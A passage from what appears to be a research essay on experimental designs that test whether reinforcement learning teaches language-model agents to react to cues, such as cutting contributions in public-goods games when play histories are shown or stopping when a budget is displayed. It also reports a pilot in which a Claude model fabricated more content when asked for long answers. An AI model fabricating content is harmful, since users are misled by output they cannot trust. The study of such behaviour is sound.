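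In ordinary play, each checkpoint plays against copies of itself, so different checkpoints also create different histories. Liu, Du and colleagues therefore used the same saved records for the SFT and Aligned checkpoints in one game, where players decide whether to contribute to a shared pool. They either showed or hid the records, and told the model either that the round was the last or that another would almost certainly follow. When another round was expected, showing the records reduced contributions by 16.3 points at SFT and 22.0 at Aligned. In a final round, it reduced them by 15.7 points at SFT and 12.0 at Aligned.

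So the Aligned checkpoint's extra reaction to the records changed by 9.4 points between the two instructions. The interval for this three-way interaction, −24.3 to +2.5, includes zero, so seven families weren't enough to establish it. More game settings probably wouldn't have helped much, because in the two games for which *COOPSHIFT* gives a breakdown, differences between families accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in the cooperation gap between SFT and base.

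The design needs several changes before it can test stopping. Every game lasted 200 rounds whatever the models did, so there were no stops to count. Forty rounds of a game are far shorter than an agent's history, and a forty-round record contains more information than a shorter one, as well as more tokens. An experimenter would need model families with separate checkpoints before and after RL, and would have those checkpoints continue saved agent runs in terse and wordy versions, each with and without a budget display.

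### What outsiders can learn about closed models

Outsiders can measure only two of the design's four cells on a closed model. They can test the finished model with and without a trigger, but they can't access its SFT checkpoint. Those tests can help show whether the model stops in response to the trigger or out of habit, but they can't show whether reward taught it to stop.

An older version of the same product can't replace the missing checkpoint, because the two may differ in too many other ways. Naboulsi therefore chose open models for the main tests.

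Results from open models may not carry over to closed ones. In a pilot with Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Naboulsi found that asking for a long answer increased fabrication more than asking for citations did. In the open checkpoints, asking for citations had the larger effect. So an experimenter who finds that RL taught several open models to react to budget notices should test whether a closed model reacts at all before suggesting that its reaction has the same origin.

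The developer could fill in the other two cells without releasing any weights. It would run the checkpoints from just before and just after RL on the same saved runs, both with the display hidden and with it shown, and publish the four rates and the number of tasks they are based on. At the sample sizes above, this would take about 1,200 short continuations and no new training.
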